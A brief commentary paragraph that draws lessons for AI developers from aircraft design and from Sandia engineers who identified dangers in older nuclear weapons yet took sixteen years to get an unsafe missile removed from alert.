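The post suggests that aircraft designers may be a better model for AI researchers than aircraft crews, because new designs nearly always work. AI developers can also learn from nuclear weapons designers. Sandia's engineers found the dangers in older weapons through tests and analysis, without waiting for an accidental detonation. But they spent sixteen years looking for someone who had both the power and a reason to take an unsafe missile off alert.
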